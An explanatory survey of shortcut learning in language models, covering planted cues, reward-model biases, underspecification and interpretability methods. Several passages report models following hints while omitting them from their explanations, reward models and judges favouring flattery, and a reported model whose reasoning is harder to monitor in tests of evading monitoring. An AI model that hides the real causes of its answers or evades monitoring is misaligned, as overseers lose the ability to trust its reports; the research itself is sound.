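Using antonyms in the usual template barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models paid little attention to what the sentence meant. They had not simply memorised which names go together, because changing the template did affect accuracy. But the grammatical pattern was not enough on its own, since random words in the same pattern reduced accuracy to between 0.13 and 0.24.

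The experiment's design makes this result likely. Every sentence states only that two things are related, so the template may be the model's best clue to which fact to give. A model that responds to the genre template with a genre is arguably doing what it learned to do. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can tie a sentence pattern to a subject, but it does not measure how often ordinary training does so.

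Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions written in fixed templates. For each question, they classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced key words with synonyms and tested the models again. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both. On a task based on SNLI, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.44 with familiar templates to 0.21 with unfamiliar ones, and Llama-4-Maverick's only from 0.84 to 0.81.

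The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick "speculative" because they could confirm only that OLMo-2-7B had trained on these tasks. The way they sorted the templates is also a problem, because any model sensitive to wording will do better on slight variations of prompts it has already answered correctly, whether or not it has linked a template to a subject. GPT-4o also did much better on the SNLI task with antonyms (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44) in familiar templates, which is hard to explain by reliance on grammar. The study did not include reasoning models.

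Planting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web or run code. When factual questions in the training data contained a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, the agents later searched unnecessarily more often on maths problems with that tag. The increase was 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. Code-related cues in the maths training problems had almost no such effect on factual questions, although the training data was equally unbalanced.

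### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish between instinctive shortcuts, which a model learns in training, and acquired shortcuts, which it picks up from the examples. For instance, if the word "flowers" appears only in examples with a positive label, the model may label a complaint about flowers positive. The examples can also link a label to a writing style or a category of words. If the example sentences about cities are negative and those about countries are positive, a model may label a new sentence negative because it names a city, even one that appears in none of the examples.

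Labels can be a cue, since a model becomes more likely to answer "A" if most of the examples in its prompt have that answer. The order of the examples also matters. In one study that Song and colleagues review, changing the order lowered performance from close to the best published result to random guessing.

An instinctive shortcut can be a bias towards what was common in pre-training. One study in the survey tested whether GPT-4 could decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all others. This suggests that GPT-4 had learned a few familiar cases instead of the general procedure.

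The models in the survey date from 2024 or earlier. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests newer training methods on Gemma and Llama models, including with misleading examples in the prompt. The models often answered every example in the prompt before the real question, so a scoring program that read only the first line recorded the wrong answer. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average on one group of cues from 0.596 to 0.546.

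When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI pairs without nouns, its accuracy on such pairs rose from 72.8% to 77.7%. Large language models did not adapt in this way when given five examples without nouns. OLMo 3 32B, for example, retained 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI whether or not the examples contained nouns.

### Drug use in clinical notes

Shortcuts can cause harm when a model extracts information about people. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models classify patients' drug use as current, past or none known, based on the social history in hospital notes. They measured the false positive rate, the share of patients with no known drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users.

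With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B had a false positive rate for drug use of 66.2% among patients who drank or used to drink alcohol, compared with 28.8% among other patients. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%. A note that someone drinks is not evidence that they take drugs, although drinking, smoking and drug use may well be correlated among patients.

To check whether the mention of alcohol caused the errors, the researchers deleted it from the notes. The rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the mention explains only 11 points of the 37-point gap. Other differences between the notes, possibly including mentions of smoking, must account for the rest.

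Sakib and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing the errors:

| Model and method | False positives, drinkers | False positives, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% |
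| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on similar notes | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Reasoning step by step halved the false positive rate for drinkers but reduced it by an even larger proportion for other patients. The gap between the groups narrowed from 37 to 27 percentage points, while the ratio of their rates rose from about two to five. The model became less likely to report drug use overall, but it still relied on the cue.

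A model can have a high error rate without relying on a shortcut. Qwen-72B, given three examples, had a false positive rate of about 53% for both smokers and non-smokers, so smoking cannot explain its mistakes. The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-70B, given no examples, made more errors for men who drank (71.2%) than for women who drank (53.7%). The researchers describe gender as another misleading cue, but they did not change the patient's gender while keeping the rest of the note the same, so men's notes may have differed in other ways. All the models in this study were open.

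### Length, format and flattery

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers in a way that should match people's preferences. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If $W(Q, R)$ is its score for answer $R$ to question $Q$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $R_1$ to $R_2$ is

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big),$$

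where $\sigma$ is the function used in logistic regression. If people's preferred answers contain more lists, the reward model may learn to score any list highly, and a chat model trained to get high scores will then write more lists. Researchers also use large language models as judges that compare other models' answers, and the same cues can distort those comparisons.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how length, list format, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect which answers models prefer. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers, making one feature stronger while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with those of people. The models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of cases. The reward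 models' choices differed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, and the judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

A strong preference for a feature is not enough to show that a model has a shortcut. For example, the reward models chose the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with people in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

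The reward models' training data contained some of these cues. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, 54.4%. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. A slight imbalance in the data may have become a much stronger preference in the models, although the study did not retrain them on balanced data to confirm this.

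Efforts to stop models from favouring a cue can bias them against it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on maths questions with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer. An older model based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was at chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to discourage a preference for length, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. The accuracy of all five models also fell, by an average of 22.6%, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

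Fein and colleagues measured flattery as agreement with a user's mistake. They used only questions that each reward model got right by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate was 31% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time.

Written instructions against flattery may not stop a reward model from favouring it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours. Its weights came from the preferences of a Gemma model following principles that discouraged flattery, yet the weight for flattery was positive. Correcting a model's reliance on one cue can also increase its reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that flattery and expressed confidence are the features most likely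 to gain influence when developers suppress a preference for length.

Recent studies differ on whether LLM judges still prefer long answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. On its scale, where zero means no preference and positive values favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

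All four of these models were also among Norman's judges, so the difference must come from the tests. Padding adds length but little content, so it tests more directly for a length shortcut. The near-zero correlations are also a little surprising, because better answers are often more complete and therefore longer, so even a fair judge might show some correlation. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of instructions and switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. Their result is encouraging, but it does not show that judges have stopped using length as a cue.

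The order of the answers still affected some language models used as judges. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still rely on a shortcut.

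### Larger models, reasoning and newer versions

Larger models do not consistently rely less on cues. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, and suggest that this is because they learn more from the examples in a prompt, including misleading patterns. In the test without nouns, OLMo 3 32B and OLMo 3 7B retained almost the same share of their accuracy on MNLI, although the larger model was 10 points better on ordinary ANLI pairs. However, Fein and colleagues found an improvement with size in a Skywork reward model based on Qwen3. The version with 0.6 billion parameters preferred the user's wrong answer in 43% of cases, compared with 24% for the version with 8 billion.

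Scores on ANLI suggest that newer models have improved at the task itself. The RoBERTa model from the original ANLI study averages 56.1% over the three rounds, while Qwen3.8-27B reaches 75.2% and Grok 4.7 reaches 77.9%. ANLI offers fewer of the usual cues than MNLI, and these models lose most of their above-chance accuracy on it when the nouns are removed. Their higher scores on complete sentences therefore probably don't come mainly from those cues.

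Grok 4.7 was the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study that reasoned before answering, and the only one that retained about as much accuracy without nouns on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). These figures cover the first 400 items of each task and use raw accuracy, because Grok doesn't provide scores for each answer. On the new items, Grok, like the other models, retained more accuracy on those in MNLI's style (50%) than on those without MNLI's cues (42%). One model is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning prevents the use of cues, and Grok's written reasoning may not mention a cue that influenced its answer.

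*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined 2,577 solutions to difficult science questions, including solutions by some of the stronger models of 2026, to find cases in which a model reached the right answer by an invalid method. Such cases became less common from GPT-5.1 to 5.2 and 5.4, and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to versions 3 and 3.1, while accuracy rose. Claude Opus improved in the same way from version 4.5 to 4.7, but version 4.8 used more invalid methods than 4.7 and scored lower. One judge from outside each model family assessed all of that family's versions, so each trend depends on its judge's reliability. An invalid method also does not always involve a spurious correlation, since a model can guess or skip a step without following any cue in its training data.

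## How does opacity hide the dependence?

A model can rely on a shortcut for a long time before anyone notices. Its test accuracy stays high because the test contains the same cue as the training data. The parameters of a neural network don't show which words it depends on, and a language model's written explanation of its answer may leave out the cue.

### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

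Researchers usually set aside a random part of a dataset as a held-out test. As Lipton points out, the usual scores require only the model's predictions and the correct labels, so they contain no information about how the model reached its answers. Let $q$ be the share of test examples in which a cue points to the right label, $a$ the model's accuracy on those examples, and $b$ its accuracy on the exceptions. The overall accuracy is

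$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

If $q = 0.9$, a gain of one point in $a$ makes up for a loss of nine points in $b$. A model that fails on most exceptions can therefore tie with one that handles them well, as in these invented figures:

| | Model A, which uses the core feature | Model B, which mostly uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the cue is right | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy where the cue is wrong | 90% | 18% |
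| **Held-out test (cue right in 90% of examples)** | **90%** | **90%** |
| New test (cue right in 50%) | 90% | 58% |
| New test (cue right in 10%) | 90% | 26% |

A larger held-out test would only measure the same 90% more precisely. Scoring the exceptions separately would reveal the difference, but only someone who already suspected the cue would do so.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases where a model needs a spurious cue to get the best score. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The marks may reflect information that the image lacks, so the best model for that dataset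 would use them, and every well-trained model should have the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, a model that doesn't use the cue could score just as well, and arbitrary details of training determine which model the researchers get.

### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classification layer, to test how much these details matter. Every run used the same examples and started from the same pre-trained parameters.

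The 100 models gave similar answers on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and for 72% of the pairs all 100 were right or all 100 were wrong. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, where rules based on shared words give the wrong answer for half the pairs. The table shows accuracy on that half, where chance is 50%.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
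|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The spread was even wider for particular sentence types. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, and from 4% to 76% for pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". No model scored above 4% on passive sentences.

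Even the best of the 100 models scored barely above chance on the lexical overlap pairs, so none had learned to avoid the shortcut reliably, but they differed in how strongly they relied on it. The original HANS study reported 16% on these pairs for a single BERT model, and another run could easily have given 5% or 40%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions with equally low loss, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models that did relatively well on the lexical overlap pairs and models that did badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

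D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pre-training, using five copies of a larger BERT that had each started from a different random point. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI, and accuracy again stayed within one point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between MultiNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so picking the model with the best MultiNLI score would hardly improve the odds of choosing one that does well on HANS. MultiNLI accuracy had a correlation of about 0.4 with accuracy on pairs with spelling errors, so held-out accuracy does predict some kinds of robustness. Because the MultiNLI scores were so close, their ranking must be partly noise, which would weaken any correlation.

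The same study found similar variation in a gender shortcut in pronoun resolution, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. One hundred models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers also tested them on sentences that mention a profession and another person, and that contain enough information to resolve the pronoun without stereotypes. For each model, they measured how much the pronoun's gender affected its choice for each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model can evidently resolve pronouns well without a strong gender shortcut, but nobody can tell from the accuracy score which models have one.

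Adding one out-of-distribution test solves only part of the problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can do well on such a test by accident and still fail elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated.

### One cue in a linear classifier and in a transformer

If scores can't separate two models, one could try reading their parameters. This works quite well for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from individual words. For a film review $x$ made up of words $w$, it calculates

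$$\log\frac{P(\text{negative}\mid x)}{P(\text{positive}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{negative})}{P(\text{positive})} + \sum_{w \in x}\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{negative})}{P(w\mid \text{positive})}.$$

Suppose an actor's name occurs in 72 negative training reviews and no positive ones, and the two classes are the same size. Adding one to each count, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 73 to 1 and a weight of $\ln 73 \approx 4.3$. The name then adds 4.3 to the "negative" score of any review that contains it, whatever the other words are. Someone who had never thought to check actors' names could sort the vocabulary by weight and find this one near the top.

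Other linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, also have one weight per word, but training sets all the weights together, which makes them harder to interpret. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. In the film reviews, a classifier with separate features for the actor's first name, surname and full name could split the effect among three modest weights, but each weight would still belong to a known piece of text. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, contrast this with deep networks, whose internal representations are extremely hard to connect to anything observable in the input.

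GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, shows why. Like BERT, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, no token can have a number to itself, and each number helps to represent many tokens. Every layer then adds two terms to the vectors:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + m^l.$$

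Here $x^l$ contains the vectors that enter layer $l$. The term $a^l$ comes from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and $m^l$ comes from a small network (an MLP) that processes each position separately. GPT-2 classifies a review using only the vector at the last position. An actor's name earlier in the review can affect the label only if attention heads carry information about it to that position. How much they carry depends on the other words, so no single parameter corresponds to the name's effect.

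Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted such a cue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* by training GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The planted names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews. The model averaged 77% accuracy on reviews with their original names. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. The model's reliance on these names would barely affect its accuracy on a held-out test with the same proportions, because so few of the test reviews would contain either name.

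The researchers traced how the "negative" actor's name affects the prediction by copying internal values between runs with different names. At the name's position, the MLPs, especially the first, add information about the actor. A few attention heads in the last layers then carry this information to the final position and shift the prediction towards a label. To check this, the researchers copied only the values along this route from a run with the planted name into a run with a neutral name. In positive reviews, the planted name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, while copying the route lowered it by 11.0, or 57% as much. In negative reviews, copying the route reproduced 69% of the name's effect. Much of the effect must have taken other routes, even though the cue was simple and the researchers had planted it themselves.

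The word "not" would be harder to study than an actor's name, because a large effect of "not" on an NLI pair's label could reflect either correct reasoning or a spurious correlation, while any effect of a name on a review's label is suspicious.

### Written reasoning that omits the cue

Large language models can explain their answers, often through a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering. Researchers test whether this reasoning includes the real causes of an answer by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it.

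*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position of the answers in their explanations, and they wrote detailed arguments for B even when it was wrong.

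In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They put a suggested answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave this answer, although they often gave a different one without the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues also note Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate the problem. An explanation can leave something out without being false, since no short account can list everything that affected an answer.

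A model can also misdescribe its method when the prompt contains no hint. Researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two numbers of that size. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

Despite such findings, many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to understand it. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o classify their claims. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

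More recent models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer that follows. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have found no words related to the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

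The share of cases in which models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. When the hint involved a professor, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the final answer in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was an earlier answer of their own, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 72.2% of cases.

These figures don't show that disclosure in the reasoning has improved since Anthropic's study. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", which a model can use without admitting that the hint affected its answer. Young reports that the method for detecting an admission can change the result by up to 30 percentage points. The 10,506 cases also include any in which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

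Ordinary details, like artificial hints, can influence a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models make decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. For each detail, a language model wrote two versions of the same application that differed only in that detail. The researchers flagged a detail if it significantly changed the acceptance rate and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even saying that the detail was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

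Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving its debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, and only the comparison reveals the effect of religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

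The effects in this study were small, and the reasoning did cite the detail for many other combinations of model and detail. The automatic editing also produced some unlikely applicants, which may have affected the results. The experiment shows that these details influenced the decisions, but not whether the influence came from correlations in the training data.

Reading a model's reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra leaves out a cue in ordinary use.

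### Is opacity the root of the problem?

Lipton objects that some problems of all supervised learning are "misattributed to the opacity of neural networks". The objection is correct about where shortcuts come from, since linear models also pick up spurious correlations.

Opacity makes a shortcut much harder to discover. In a readable version of the pneumonia model, a doctor could see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and object before a hospital used the model. With a neural network, someone would first have to suspect a problem with asthma and then test how it affects the prediction. Lipton's argument shows that finding a shortcut and preventing one are separate problems, but it doesn't remove the case for interpretability.

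Seeing what a model depends on doesn't remove the dependence. Lipton describes how the credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. FICO acknowledges that people can still manipulate the scores. Applicants can raise theirs by asking for higher credit limits, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any more able to repay a loan. People also can't tell from a weight alone whether a correlation is spurious, since that depends on the task.

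Researchers can still use a readable classifier to help investigate an opaque one. They can train the readable classifier on the same data and treat the features with the largest weights as a list of possible cues. To find out which of these cues a neural network relies on, they have to examine the network itself.

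## What do interpretation methods reveal?

Interpretation methods can show which words, training examples or internal components affect a model's prediction. Researchers have found shortcuts by examining each of these. However, the methods often disagree about the same prediction, and a person still has to judge whether an important word is a spurious cue or relevant to the task.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Anyone searching a model for shortcuts needs a faithful explanation. If a classifier of film reviews relies on an actor's name, a faithful explanation will highlight the name. One that highlights "dull" and "boring" instead may look more sensible, but it hides the classifier's reliance on the name.

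### Deleting one word at a time

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes. Take the premise "A man naps on a bench" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping", with invented figures for the model's output:

| Hypothesis | Probability of contradiction | Fall |
|---|---|---|
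| Nobody is sleeping | 0.92 | |
| is sleeping | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Nobody is | 0.88 | 0.04 |

"Nobody" scores 0.57 and "sleeping" scores 0.04. The high score doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because without "nobody" the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise. The low score is more suspicious. "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts the premise only because the man is asleep, so a model that compares the two sentences should become much less confident when "sleeping" is removed.

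Deleting a word often leaves ungrammatical text, and the model may react to that rather than to the missing word. Deletion can also miss cues that duplicate each other. If a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "not", and either is enough for the model to answer "contradiction", deleting one of them will change little, so both will get low scores.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME

Gradient methods score every word at once. A network represents each token $i$ as a vector $x_i$, and $f_c(x)$ is its output for class $c$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$ describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in that vector. It consists of hundreds of numbers, so researchers have to reduce it to a single score. Two common choices are

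$$s_i = \|\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i.$$

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient and is never negative. Gradient times input can be positive or negative, so it can separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

Gradients can be close to zero even for an important word, because a confident model's output may have levelled off. Suppose the output is $\min(x, 1)$ and the input is $x = 2$. A tiny change in $x$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ fell to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points between a baseline $b$, which stands for an input without information, and the real input:

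$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right).$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. For text, it is less obvious what input would contain no information. Researchers have used zero vectors, padding, and the tokens for unknown or masked words as baselines.

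LIME needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words hidden, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If $m_{ji}$ is 1 when copy $j$ contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the model's output for that copy and $\pi_j$ is the copy's weight, LIME minimises

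$$\sum_j \pi_j \Big(p_j - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_{ji}\Big)^2,$$

and uses each $w_i$ as the score of word $i$. To apply this to the toy example, suppose that hiding both "nobody" and "sleeping" gives a probability of 0.33. With equal weights, the score for "nobody" is the average of its effects with and without "sleeping", $(0.57 + 0.55)/2 = 0.56$, and the score for "sleeping" is 0.03. A linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a word that matters only in combination with another.

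Salience heatmaps have exposed shortcuts in medical images, where classifiers relied on doctors' marks or tags. With text, salience methods can contradict each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied several of them to one sentence that BERT had classified by sentiment. The L2 norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with a label would not know which result to believe.

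### Does attention explain a prediction?

An attention layer gives each position $t$ in the text a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. The network makes its prediction from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $h_t$ is its internal vector for that position. The weights seem to explain the prediction, so researchers often displayed them as a heatmap and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for it.

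Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. They first compared attention with gradients and with word deletion, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the text classification datasets, the average correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight at a position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there was important.

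Jain and Wallace then kept the network's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". Moving it to other words, mainly "was", left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Alternative weights like these existed for many texts, but much less often for the notes of patients with diabetes, which contain a few words that determine the answer. Jain and Wallace argue that if two very different heatmaps fit the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

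Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text, which makes it easy to find some that work, whereas in a network a trained component calculates them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several.

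They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score on a news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset could not settle the question. They then trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. Its loss for each text was

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention},$$

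where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Such networks did exist, and their accuracy was similar to the original's, but they could not change the attention as much as Jain and Wallace's search had done.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, they should improve the network's performance. The table shows its F1 scores.

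| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four datasets, so they aren't arbitrary. But weights on any word that predicts the label can do well on this test. If an actor's name was associated with bad reviews in both the training and the test data, weight on that name would help the simple network whether or not the LSTM had used it.

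Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations, and they accepted that their adversarial models are a reason for caution about faithfulness. Faithfulness is what matters for finding shortcuts, so an attention heatmap can at most provide hypotheses to test. Later work did not end the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a review that argues that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several changes to attention that researchers proposed in response, and cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

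### Testing the methods with planted shortcuts

Comparing attention with gradients can't show which is right, because nobody knows what the network used. Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting a shortcut. A summary by Filippova and Ebert (2022), also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describes one version. The researchers added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to BERT's vocabulary. When both appeared in a film review, whichever came first determined the label. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" was negative because "zeroa" came first. Some training reviews contained only one of the words and kept their normal label.

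The researchers next had to confirm that the model used the shortcut. They tested it on reviews whose labels followed the planted rule, and it scored close to 100%, while a model trained on the original data scored 50%. Only the planted words could explain the difference, so a faithful method should rank them first. If the shortcut has $k$ words and $D$ is the set of test examples, the precision of a method is

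$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ words} \,\cap\, \text{planted words}|}{k}.$$

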